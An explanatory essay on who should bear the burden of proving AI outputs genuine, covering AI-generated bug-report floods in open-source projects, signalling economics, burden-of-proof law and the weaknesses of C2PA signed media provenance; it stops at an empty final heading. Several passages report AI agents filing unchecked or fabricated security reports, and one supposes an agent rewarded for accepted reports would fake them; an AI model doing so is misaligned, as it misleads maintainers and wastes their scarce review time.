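# Who should bear the burden of proving that an AI output is genuine

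## What counts as genuine and who can be asked to prove it

AI systems now write bug reports, software patches and research papers, and they make pictures of events that never took place. Much of this output looks like careful human work, and the people who receive it have to decide whether to rely on it. An output is genuine if what its maker claims about it is true. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence that an output is genuine, and the risk of losing if that evidence is insufficient. The term comes from the law, but scientific journals, news organisations and software projects assign the same burden every day, mostly without naming it.

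The developers of QEMU, a free program that lets one computer imitate another, had to decide where to place the burden of proof in 2026. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, by QEMU developer Bennée (2026), describes how bug reports began to climb around March, when language models became better at diagnosing security flaws. The most from a single reporter was 120 seemingly valid issues, filed within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and came with its own test program. It took a long read to find the complaint, which was that QEMU shuts down if someone tampers with the data it receives while a virtual machine moves between hosts. Bennée could not tell whether that was serious and thought a specialist would have to look.

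Any of three parties could find out which of the 120 bugs exist. The reporter is the producer, the party that makes or submits an output and wants others to accept it. The reporter could have tested each finding and discarded the failures. Bennée asks reporters to disclose their use of AI, review the text and propose a patch. QEMU's maintainers, who look after its code, are the recipient, the party that must decide whether to rely on the output. The bugs could also be checked by a certifier, a third party that checks an output or its producer and vouches for it to many recipients. The code-hosting company GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried something close to this. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project that started from thousands of unchecked AI findings and passed on only 99, each checked first and sent privately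 to one of six open-source projects.

How much work a check takes depends on who does it. Ma (2026) points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a scientific paper's author structures an argument once, while every referee and reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Bug reports have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, wants AI-assisted reports to state which version of the code the agent analysed so that maintainers don't have to guess. The reporter can write that down in seconds. Based on effort alone, the producer should usually do the work, but the producer also has a reason to want a particular answer.

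### Origin, integrity and substance

A claim that an output is genuine can be about its origin, integrity or substance. Origin is who or what made the output, and when. Integrity is whether anyone has changed it since. Substance is whether what it reports is true, for example that an experiment took place, a bug exists or the code works. For a QEMU bug report, proof of origin would identify the person and the model behind the text, and proof of integrity would show that the text in the tracker is the text they sent, but neither would show whether the bug is real.

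A photograph can carry a valid signature and still mislead. Suppose a photographer pays actors to stage a riot, records it with a camera that signs its files in the format of C2PA, the industry coalition for media provenance, and captions the picture as a real riot. The signature is valid and every pixel is as the camera recorded it, but the caption is false. C2PA's own explainer says that provenance can help establish where a file came from and what happened to it, but cannot by itself establish that the content is true. European law has a similar limit. Under the EU's regulation on electronic trust services, published on EUR-Lex, a "qualified" electronic seal (an organisation's digital stamp, backed by a supervised provider) creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. A company that seals an invoice for goods it never delivered still gets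 both presumptions.

A missing or broken signature does not show that content is false or misleading, either. If an editor crops a signed photograph in software that does not support the format, the file will no longer match its signed record, even if the crop misleads nobody. An unsigned, anonymous paper can contain a correct result. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) therefore propose recording the origin of a claim separately from the evidence for it, because a researcher's claim is not necessarily reliable and an AI system's claim may become reliable once someone independent has examined it. A project that judges reports only by whether an AI wrote them will reject some true reports and accept some false ones.

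Direct evidence of substance can support a narrower claim than the producer makes. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a maintainer's account, describes a report of a possible denial-of-service attack, in which an outsider makes a program unavailable. The demonstration called an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it, and the report never showed how an attacker could reach that function through the public interface. The demonstration was evidence that the function mishandles certain data, but not that anyone could attack the software.

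### Four parties behind one producer

"Producer" can cover the developer who trains the AI model, the operator who builds a product or agent on it, the user who sets the task, and the agent itself, which may choose the steps and submit the result. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the open-source agent OpenClaw already lets almost anyone set up a program that searches projects for bugs and files reports on its own. Popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week, by one estimate in the article, and some now receive hundreds at once.

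These parties want different things. A user may want a bounty, a publication or credit for a patch. An operator wants customers to see finished tasks. A developer wants people to keep using the model, and watermarking its output may put some of them off. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT partly for fear of losing usage. An agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to. If those reward accepted reports rather than true ones, the agent may have a reason to fake reports even when its user and developer have none.

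Lawmakers have divided the duty in different ways. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 US and EU bills and laws from January 2022 to January 2025. Of these, 26 required users to disclose AI content, 14 required model providers to add disclosures, and some required both. The user often knows best what the content is for, but is also most likely to want to deceive with it. Voluntary disclosure looks weak in software as well. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of the code submissions that maintainers flagged as low-value AI output. That sample leaves out AI-written code that maintainers didn't flag, so the rate for all AI-written code could be quite different.

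The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, put the duty on the human submitter, who must review the code and take full responsibility for it. Under their *AI Coding Assistants* guidance, an AI agent may not add the line that certifies a contribution's legal origin, and the assistant "must never send anything itself". This gives maintainers a person to question and, if necessary, exclude, but that person may not be able to answer. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many submitters now lack the basic knowledge to help with follow-up questions about the flaws they report.

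*AI Identity* (2026) points out that when agents are involved, origin means both where the content came from and where the agent came from, including which model the agent runs on and who deployed it. A signed image can carry the name of the model that made it without showing whose agent ordered it.

### The settings of a burden

An institution that assigns a burden of proof makes four choices, and it can change any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

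The burden of proof determines who must bring evidence, and it can fall on different parties for different questions within one dispute. Under a model jury instruction in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), the party that offers a recording must authenticate it, while the burden of persuasion in the overall case stays where the court has put it. *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, a workshop report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, recommends that the burden for deepfakes not fall on the consumer.

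What counts as genuine also determines how strong the evidence must be. For a non-trivial bug, the Linux guidance requires an AI assistant to attempt a reproducer, a small test that reliably triggers the fault, and in nearly all cases to write a fix and confirm that it works. Stricter requirements stop more false reports but place a greater burden on honest producers. According to *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), research audits that need a lot of computing power may disadvantage groups with few resources.

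The default rule determines how people treat an output when nobody has proved anything about it. Linux maintainers may ignore a report that lacks a reproducer. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. A sensible default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Leaving out an unproven patch keeps the software as it was, but ignoring an unproven bug report may leave a security hole open. For this reason, QEMU's developers could not simply discard the flood of reports, and Bennée recounts their debates over how much effort to spend on those that might be slop.

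The remaining choice is who is held responsible if the result is wrong. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) argues that lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because courts sanction those who file invented citations, so lawyers lose more by skipping the check than by doing it. The European trust-services regulation puts similar pressure on certifiers. Anyone harmed by an ordinary provider's breach of its duties must prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas a qualified provider, whose seals and time stamps enjoy the legal presumptions, must prove that it did not.

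The table gives the usual arrangement in three fields, using EU rules for media. Individual journals and projects depart from it.

| Field | Who brings evidence | How strong it must be | Default rule | Who pays if a fake passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media | AI providers mark output; those who deploy AI label deepfakes | A machine-readable mark or visible label | Unsettled: a missing mark proves little | Mainly viewers and the people depicted; sometimes the party that failed to label |
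| Science | Authors describe their work; referees look for faults | A written account that convinces a few referees | Referees assume that the experiments took place as described | Readers who build on the result; authors, if someone exposes them |
| Code | Contributors explain and test; maintainers review | Working code and, increasingly, a reproducer | Patches stay out until a maintainer accepts them; bug reports usually get a look | Maintainers and users of the software |

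For media, the producer's marking and labelling duties under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026, but they do not require an independent audit of the marks, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that recipients have no duty to work out whether a file legally counts as a deepfake.

Trusting authors by default made more sense in science when a plausible paper took months of skilled work, because the effort kept many unserious authors away. Ma argues that AI has weakened this filter without making verification easier to the same degree. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) adds that the features journals use for initial screening may now reveal less about a paper's quality. In software, even valid security reports take up maintainers' time. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool,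 expects a rise in good reports to worsen maintainers' overload, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

### Error and strategic fabrication

A false output may be an honest error or strategic fabrication, which is false evidence made to pass a known check. The two can look identical. Cao cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, in which at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Some of those authors may have trusted a language model that invented references. A referee who looked up every reference would catch the invented ones, but an author who set out to deceive and expected this check would cite real papers and invent the data.

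Financial auditors have long made this distinction. According to KyCPA's *Auditing Fraud Risk in the Current Environment*, a course for accountants, auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because fraud may involve forgery and other schemes to conceal it. The PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, an archived American auditing standard, states that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in authentication. Asking a second source does not always help, since an outside party colluding with management can send the auditor a false confirmation.

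A check's detection rate for honest mistakes does not carry over to a producer who can select false reports that pass it. Suppose a check catches 90% of false reports that arise from honest mistakes. The mistakes bear no relation to the check, so one in ten gets through. Now suppose a dishonest producer can run the same check in private. The producer can generate false reports until one passes and submit only that one, at a cost that falls as generation gets cheaper. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 22 attempts passes is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If the check gives the same answer each time, a recipient who repeats it on the submitted report will catch nothing.

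The recipient learns more from a test that the producer could not rehearse or whose conditions the producer did not choose. A maintainer who reruns the denial-of-service demonstration exactly as supplied will see it work every time. The maintainer can instead test the report's claim by sending the same data through the public interface with the usual safeguards in place, without needing to know whether the reporter was lying or mistaken.

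## How the burden changes the reward for faking

Deciding who must prove an output genuine also changes how profitable it is to fake one. Suppose a producer is considering submitting a false bug report. If the recipient believes it, the producer gains G, perhaps a bounty. The report and its supporting evidence cost f to make, whether or not anyone believes them. The recipient catches the fake with probability x, and the producer then gains nothing and loses L, such as a deposit, a good reputation or a job.

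The producer can expect to make (1 − x)G − xL − f. This is positive, and faking pays, unless

x ≥ (G − f) / (G + L).

Each arrangement of the burden affects a different part of this condition. A producer who has to supply evidence must forge the evidence as well as the claim, which raises f. If the recipient has to check, x depends on how much time the recipient can spare. A certifier that keeps track of producers across many recipients can raise L, because a faker it has exposed can't just move on to the next recipient.

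### How much checking deters a faker

If G = 100 and L = 50, cutting the forging cost from 50 to 1 raises the required x from 0.33 to 0.66. A recipient who could deter fakers by catching one fake in three must then catch two in three. If the producer uses a disposable account and has nothing to lose (L = 0), the same cut raises the required x from 0.50 to 0.99.

| Forging cost | Required x if L = 0 | Required x if L = 50 | Required x if L = 900 |
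|---|---|---|---|
| f = 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| f = 1 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes such a fall in f. Realistic fakes used to require skills such as video editing or voice acting, but now take a prompt or an off-the-shelf service. Attackers can also keep generating outputs until one looks right to the intended audience. This lowers the actual x while the required x rises.

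As f approaches zero, the required x rises toward a ceiling of G/(G + L), which is 0.67 when G = 100 and L = 50. Once forging costs 1, making it a hundred times cheaper barely changes the required x. More capable AI can still make fakes harder to catch, so an institution facing nearly free forgery has to improve detection, raise the penalty or reduce the reward.

A large penalty can make up for weak detection, but honest producers may end up paying it. If a recipient catches only 10% of fakes and f = 1, L must be at least 890 to deter a faker. If the same check also wrongly flags 10% of honest reports, an honest producer with 100 to gain can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 890 = 1, before the cost of finding the bug, and would probably stop reporting. Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, subtracts an expected fine from a manipulator's payoff in much the same way and concludes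 that high enough penalties deter manipulation. Zhang's payoff formula has no term for honest people who are wrongly accused.

The number of submissions matters too. Say a maintainer has time to examine 40 reports and catches 90% of the fakes among them. If 100 reports arrive and the maintainer accepts the rest unread, x is 0.36. If 400 arrive, x falls to 0.09, although the maintainer does the same work. If the maintainer instead rejects unread reports, then with 100 reports, f = 1 and L = 50, a faker expects to lose 15. A faker with a disposable account still expects to gain 3, since a bad report takes so little to send. The rule also throws out 60% of the true reports, which is a serious loss when some of them describe security holes.

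### Evidence that costs the faker more

Requiring evidence from producers helps only if honest producers can supply it more easily than fakers can. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, and Michael Spence set out the reasoning in 1973 using education as the example. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, some level of education may be worth the effort only for them. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

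Suppose a recipient will pay 100 for a report it believes, and each page of supporting evidence costs an honest producer 10 and a faker 40. If the recipient requires three pages, an honest producer would spend 30 and a faker 120, so only the honest producer complies. If AI cuts the faker's cost to 20 a page, three pages cost 60 and fakers start sending them. The recipient can deter fakers again by requiring six pages, but the honest producer then spends 60 to earn the same 100. If the faker's cost falls to 10 a page, any requirement long enough to stop fakers will also stop honest producers.

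Evidence that is easy to produce does not cause this problem by itself. If AI cut the effort per page to a tenth for both, to 1 and 4, a thirty-page requirement would separate the two with the same total effort from each as before. But the recipient would have to read thirty pages instead of three. QEMU's maintainers had the same reading problem with the 4,000-word bug report.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) applies Spence's reasoning to "human-made" labels. Buyers pay a premium for the label, and it stays informative only while a false claim costs an AI producer more than the premium, counting legal liability and damage to reputation. The paper adds that the label has some protection because AI-made goods cannot become human-made. That seems too optimistic, since a seller can put a false label on an AI-made picture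 for free and loses something only if somebody discovers the lie.

### When recipients read silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied sellers who can stay silent about quality but cannot lie about it. Suppose four sellers have goods worth 100, 70, 40 and 10. If none of them discloses anything, buyers will pay the average, 55. The sellers with goods worth 100 and 70 do better by proving what their goods are worth. Buyers then know that a silent seller has goods worth 40 or 10 and will pay only 25, so the seller with goods worth 40 discloses too. Only the seller with goods worth 10 stays silent, so buyers correctly treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

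A recipient could use the same logic on a producer who declines to hand over raw data or an original camera file. The logic works well when everyone knows that the producer has the evidence and could show it cheaply. If disclosure costs 20 in the example, the seller with goods worth 40 would gain only 15 by disclosing, so that seller stays silent. Buyers then cannot tell that seller from the worst one. Recipients can also infer less from silence when some honest producers never had the evidence, for example because their older cameras do not sign files.

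Disclosure fails altogether if sellers can lie as easily as they can tell the truth. If the seller with goods worth 10 could forge proof that they were worth 100, all four sellers would present the same proof and buyers would go back to paying 55. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proves a result of this kind for networks in which AI agents advertise their abilities to one another. If nobody verifies the advertisements, an unreliable agent can easily copy a reliable agent's words, and the agents looking for help can only assume that each advertiser is of average reliability. Since reliability earns nothing extra, no provider invests in it, and over time the average falls to the level of the unreliable agents.

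### Can honest producers still stand out?

Economists have recently studied what happens to costly signals when AI makes them easier to imitate. Most of these studies are about workers and employers, and the imitators are less able workers rather than forgers. The situation is similar to forgery, though, because one side has an advantage in producing evidence and AI may shrink that advantage.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who submit output to show their ability. Abler workers produce more with the same effort, and an AI industry sells output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. In one equilibrium, employers still learn every worker's ability, however cheap the AI output is. Weaker workers buy some of what they submit, so stronger workers have to submit more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers put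 in more effort than they did before it existed. When the submitted work has no value of its own, as with homework, no worker gains from AI in this equilibrium, and all but some of the weakest are worse off.

This result depends on which equilibrium one expects. Workers who buy output all pay the same price for an extra unit, and in equilibrium the extra pay for submitting it exactly covers that price. A weaker buyer therefore loses nothing by submitting as much as a stronger one. The model also has equilibria in which the weakest workers submit the same amount, so employers cannot tell them apart. Cetemen and Ozdenoren choose the fully separating equilibrium and show that it survives two small changes to the model. But a recipient might not want to rely on people who are indifferent about imitating others.

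In Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, an AI provider's prices help determine whether a cover letter can honestly signal an applicant's ability. Applicants have one of two levels of ability, and AI saves the less able more effort. When a provider charges a membership fee, less able applicants find it worth paying before abler ones do. For some range of quality, they can then improve a letter more easily than abler applicants who still write by hand. An abler applicant who wants to stand out has to write a letter better than any in this range, and if recognition isn't worth that much, everyone sends the same letter. Competition between providers with the same technology removes the membership fee and lowers the usage price to the cost of computing. Abler applicants then send letters that the less able don't find worth imitating. The less able send a basic letter without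 paying for AI, and employers can tell the groups apart. However, development costs may keep competitors out and leave a single provider that profits when employers can't tell the groups apart.

Vaccari also includes evidence that is hard to replace with AI, such as a supervised work trial. With enough of it, employers can always identify the abler applicants, but a partial increase can reduce what they learn. In one example, the employer initially has no capacity for such trials, and the AI provider earns most by selling to the abler group, whose letters reveal their ability. Raising the minimum capacity to 90% of what would be needed for trials alone to separate the groups shrinks that market. The provider then sells to the less able group instead, both groups submit the same evidence, and the employer learns less than before. The example is constructed, but it gives a reason not to assume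 that every additional check improves information.

The best field evidence comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which analysed about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation better on this scale improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen 42%, to $14.85.

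The reason seems to be that applications had revealed how much effort workers put in. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application tended to write a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, even though they averaged under a minute and a half per application. Applications written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 for tailoring on average, against 5.16 for applications before ChatGPT, but those that took longer tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the application.

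Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. They estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT, and the simulated change is more extreme than the observed one because employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

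Employers can also judge applicants by their reputation. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform and found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who wrote their own letters got less credit for tailoring them. The correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%, and the study found no change in overall hiring or wages. Relying more on reputation gives recipients some protection, but it favours established workers over newcomers. An honest newcomer to a software project would probably face the same difficulty.

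AI does not always narrow the gap. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI's effect on evaluators' accuracy depends on whether it helps experts or non-experts more. In experiments with job applications and start-up pitches, letting candidates use ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average. It reduced errors for candidates from non-English-speaking countries, because it helped the experts among them considerably more than the non-experts. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learn that applicants use language models place more value on good letters written by people. This helps an honest writer only if the recruiter can tell that a person wrote the letter.

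Cetemen and Ozdenoren think stronger producers can stand out by doing more, Vaccari thinks this depends on how AI companies sell their products, and on Freelancer.com the old way of standing out has become much less effective. The disagreement may arise partly because some settings leave more room to do more than others. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, submissions can grow without limit. But a cover letter can only be so well tailored to a short job advertisement, and once AI reaches that level, an honest applicant cannot improve on it. Reports and papers face a similar limit because recipients have limited time to read.

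A burden on the producer is most likely to keep working when it asks for evidence that is easier to produce if the claim is true. Bug reporters and experimenters may be able to supply such evidence, while job applicants can't. A polished description of a bug takes about the same effort to write whether or not the bug exists. A small program that triggers the bug on the recipient's own unmodified copy of the software is fairly easy to write if the bug exists, but may be impossible if it doesn't. Better writing tools do little to reduce that difference in difficulty.

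### The cheapest source of evidence

Even when the producer can supply good evidence, someone else might be able to supply it at lower cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In 1997, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier applied a related argument to burdens of proof. In their basic model, either side in a lawsuit can produce evidence that settles the disputed fact, but the side with the burden will produce it only if it is favourable. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is therefore its cost of producing the evidence multiplied by the probability that the facts are on its side.

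The party that can prove its case at the lowest cost should not always bear the burden. Suppose a photographer can prove that a picture is real at a cost of 1, while a challenger would have to spend 10 to prove that it is fake. If 95% of such pictures are real, giving photographers the burden costs 0.95 per picture, because nearly all of them have to produce proof. Giving challengers the burden costs only 0.50, because they need to act in just 5% of cases, so it is cheaper to presume that pictures are real. Once more than one picture in eleven is fake, it is cheaper to give photographers the burden, and they should have to prove their pictures are real. A large increase in AI fakes can therefore justify moving the burden to the producer even if the cost of proof has not changed for either side.

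The argument assumes that the evidence produced is true. With bug reports, the reporter can often get the facts most easily but also has the most to gain from misrepresenting them. If forged evidence is accepted, fakers will submit it alongside honest reporters, and the recipient will have saved effort but still be unable to tell which reports are genuine. The relevant effort is the total needed to get evidence the recipient can trust, including the effort of checking it.

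Suppose a reporter needs 2 units of effort to test a bug and a maintainer needs 20 to do the same test from scratch. Having the reporter do it saves 18 units if the maintainer can trust the evidence. If the maintainer needs 15 units to check that the evidence is honest, the total is 17 and most of the saving is lost. The maintainer could instead audit one report in five at random and accept the others, which lowers the average total to 5. But even if the audits never miss a fake, x, the chance of catching one, is now only 0.2. With G = 100 and f = 1, the penalty must be at least 395 to deter a faker, and a reporter with a disposable account can escape it. Giving the producer most of the work therefore saves effort only if the recipient can verify the evidence easily or has some way to penalize a dishonest producer.

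### One check for many recipients

A certifier can make an expensive check affordable by doing it once for many companies. Suppose 100 companies are considering the same piece of software, a proper check costs 20, and there is a 10% chance that the software does not do what its producer claims. If it doesn't, each company that relies on it loses 50. Each company's expected loss is 5, so none has reason to spend 20 on its own check, but their combined expected loss is 500. A certifier could check the software once and charge each company 0.20. Each company would also have to pay whatever it costs to confirm that the certificate is real. GitHub and Microsoft did something similar in their pilot when they checked AI findings before any maintainer had to read them.

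Recipients may not arrange this on their own, since each would prefer that another paid for the check. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a related problem among people who use AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each may find it sensible to accept the output without checking, but when enough people do so, shared standards of knowledge decline and everyone is worse off. Hila argues that institutional norms can help people escape the dilemma.

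A shared check also makes a successful fake more valuable. Suppose deceiving one recipient is worth 1 and a convincing forgery costs 2, so nobody would forge for a single recipient. If 100 recipients rely on one certifier, deceiving it is worth 100, and with a penalty of L = 50 for being caught, the certifier must catch 65% of fakes to make forgery unprofitable. With 10,000 recipients and the same penalty, it must catch 99.5%. Charging each of the 10,000 a fee of 0.20 would pay for a check a hundred times as expensive as the same fee from 100 recipients would, but a certifier paid by producers may not want to carry it out.

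## Signed provenance: the producer proves a file's origin

Under C2PA's format for signed media records, the producer does nearly all the work of proving origin. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony among the members of C2PA's steering committee. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the format attaches a Content Credential, a signed record of how someone made and edited the file. The recipient's software can check the record automatically, and nobody knows a practical way to forge the signature without the signer's secret key. This evidence seems easy for honest producers to supply and very hard for fakers, unless fakers can get a false picture signed without forging the signature.

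### How a photograph gets its record

C2PA relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and public-key signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. Each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. A camera uses its private key to compute a signature from a photo's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the hash, but cannot use that key to make new signatures.

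Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the format. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record, which the camera puts together as follows:

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them must list what happened to the file, in this case that the camera created it. Others can give the time, the place and the camera model.
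2. It hashes the picture and stores the hash as another assertion, which ties the record to this particular file.
3. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the camera's public key.
5. If it is online, it sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time.

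An AI image generator goes through the same steps, but its assertions record that software generated the picture. OpenAI has a page where anyone can upload an image or audio file and check it for such a record.

A newspaper's picture editor then crops the photograph. The crop changes the hash, so the editing program has to make a new record. The program lists the original as an "ingredient", notes whether the original's record passed its checks, describes the crop, hashes the cropped picture and signs the new claim with its own key. Readers receive the cropped picture without the original, so their software has nothing to compare with the camera's hash. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the software can confirm only that an earlier check took place. Readers have to trust that the editing program did that check properly.

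The reader's software hashes the cropped picture and compares the result with the hash in the record. It checks the signature with the public key and traces the certificate to an authority it accepts. The timestamp helps show that the signature dates from before the certificate expired. If the camera was offline, someone can add a timestamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid. Without a timestamp, the record fails the check once the certificate expires.

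*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), reports that some signed files can no longer be verified, partly for this reason. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months.

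### Reattaching a lost record

C2PA calls the hash in the record a hard binding because it stops matching if anyone changes the data it covers. But a producer may leave some data, such as the location, outside the hash so that someone can remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool that C2PA had certified displayed the false location without any warning.

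A soft binding helps software find a record that has been separated from its file. One type is an invisible watermark, a pattern of slight changes to the pixels that carries an identification number, which software uses to look up a stored copy of the record. The other type is a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture's general appearance, so that similar pictures give similar fingerprints. Because a fingerprint can match the wrong picture, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

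Researchers at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, listed 60 combinations of results from checking a file's attached record, watermark and fingerprint (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication*). Only 20 gave high confidence, and none of those relied on a fingerprint match alone. In all 20, either the attached record was valid and its hash matched the file, or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched.

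Watermarks are less useful on social media because platforms often change a picture's resolution, which leaves a robust watermark readable but breaks the hash. The watermark can still lead to the original's record, but the failed hash doesn't show whether the platform resized the picture or someone replaced a face in it. Young and colleagues recommend making such uncertain results available to forensic investigators but not to the general public. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also describes a use for such results, since a watermark that disagrees with the signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. The recipient, or an expert working for the recipient, therefore has to do some of the checking again.

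### The certifiers behind the signature

A signature by itself shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the file. Anyone can generate a pair of keys in seconds and sign a fake with them, so the reader needs a reason to trust the key. Under C2PA's system, certifiers provide that reason.

C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities that may issue certificates for products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that certified checking software must use this list to decide whether a record comes from an acceptable signer. A second list covers the authorities that issue timestamps. A camera's maker must put the product through C2PA's conformance programme before an authority on the trust list issues the certificate, so a photographer can't get one just by having an honest reputation. C2PA charges no licence fee for the format, but the authorities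 set their own prices for certificates.

The conformance programme opened in 2025. It has two security levels, and the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The certificate states the product's level, so a cautious recipient could accept only records from devices at the higher level.

Before the programme existed, C2PA's Verify website used an interim trust list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026 and no longer adds certificates to it. Certificates already on the list remain usable until they expire, and pictures signed with them before then still count as valid under the older rules. Checking software must distinguish these pictures from those signed under the official list and may reject them, so the same unaltered photograph can pass in one checker and fail in another. After the freeze,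 the Content Authenticity Initiative still described the Verify website as using the interim list.

The value of the programme's approval is in dispute. C2PA says the programme makes sure products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance, without examining how a product works or reading its source code. They also found no defined security requirements for the software that checks records. C2PA does publish such requirements for products that create records, so the gap is most serious for recipients, who gain little from a well-protected camera if their checking software accepts bad certificates.

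### What a valid signature proves

If a record passes every check, the reader knows that nobody has changed the hashed data since the signature and that the signing key belongs to a product C2PA's authorities accept. The rest of the record is the signer's own statements, which may be false. The record may also leave out events, such as an edit made before the first signature.

How much a reader can trust the signed statements depends on where the signing took place. Young and colleagues think high confidence is possible when an AI company generates and signs a picture on its own secured servers, because the people who run the servers want the system to work. They do not think it is possible with a conventional offline camera, whose owner controls the device and may want to deceive. The system is therefore most reliable when an AI company states that a picture is artificial, and less reliable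 when someone claims that a picture came from a camera, which is what a faker most wants to claim about an artificial picture.

An accurate record can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces this to a label such as "AI-generated", the attacker has discredited a real photograph without forging anything. Young and colleagues suggest showing readers a thumbnail of the original and marking the area that changed, so they can judge whether the edit matters.

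### Records that never reach the reader

C2PA's security guidance states that the format does not protect against the complete removal of a record. A screenshot is enough to remove one, and platforms can also lose records when they process uploads, without any intent to deceive.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) is the most recent published test of several platforms. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms to see whether the platforms would label them as AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. In Indicator's October 2025 audit, the same five platforms had together labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Every platform except Instagram had improved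 by March.

These figures do not show how often platforms remove records, because a missing label can have other causes. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces several of the failures to incompatible formats. Meta's generator marked its pictures with an older, unsigned kind of metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Instagram seemed to read that kind but not C2PA records. Pinterest read both but missed Google's records, which used a different version of the C2PA format from OpenAI's. A photographer who signs every picture cannot control which formats platforms read, but all these companies could have agreed on one, and Google, Meta and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee.

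Signed files are also still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count, found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 images it sampled in mid-2026, or 0.22%. Because so few files are signed, a missing record is weak evidence of whether a picture is real. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep such records where technically feasible, which should at least help the files that are signed.

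### Getting a false picture signed

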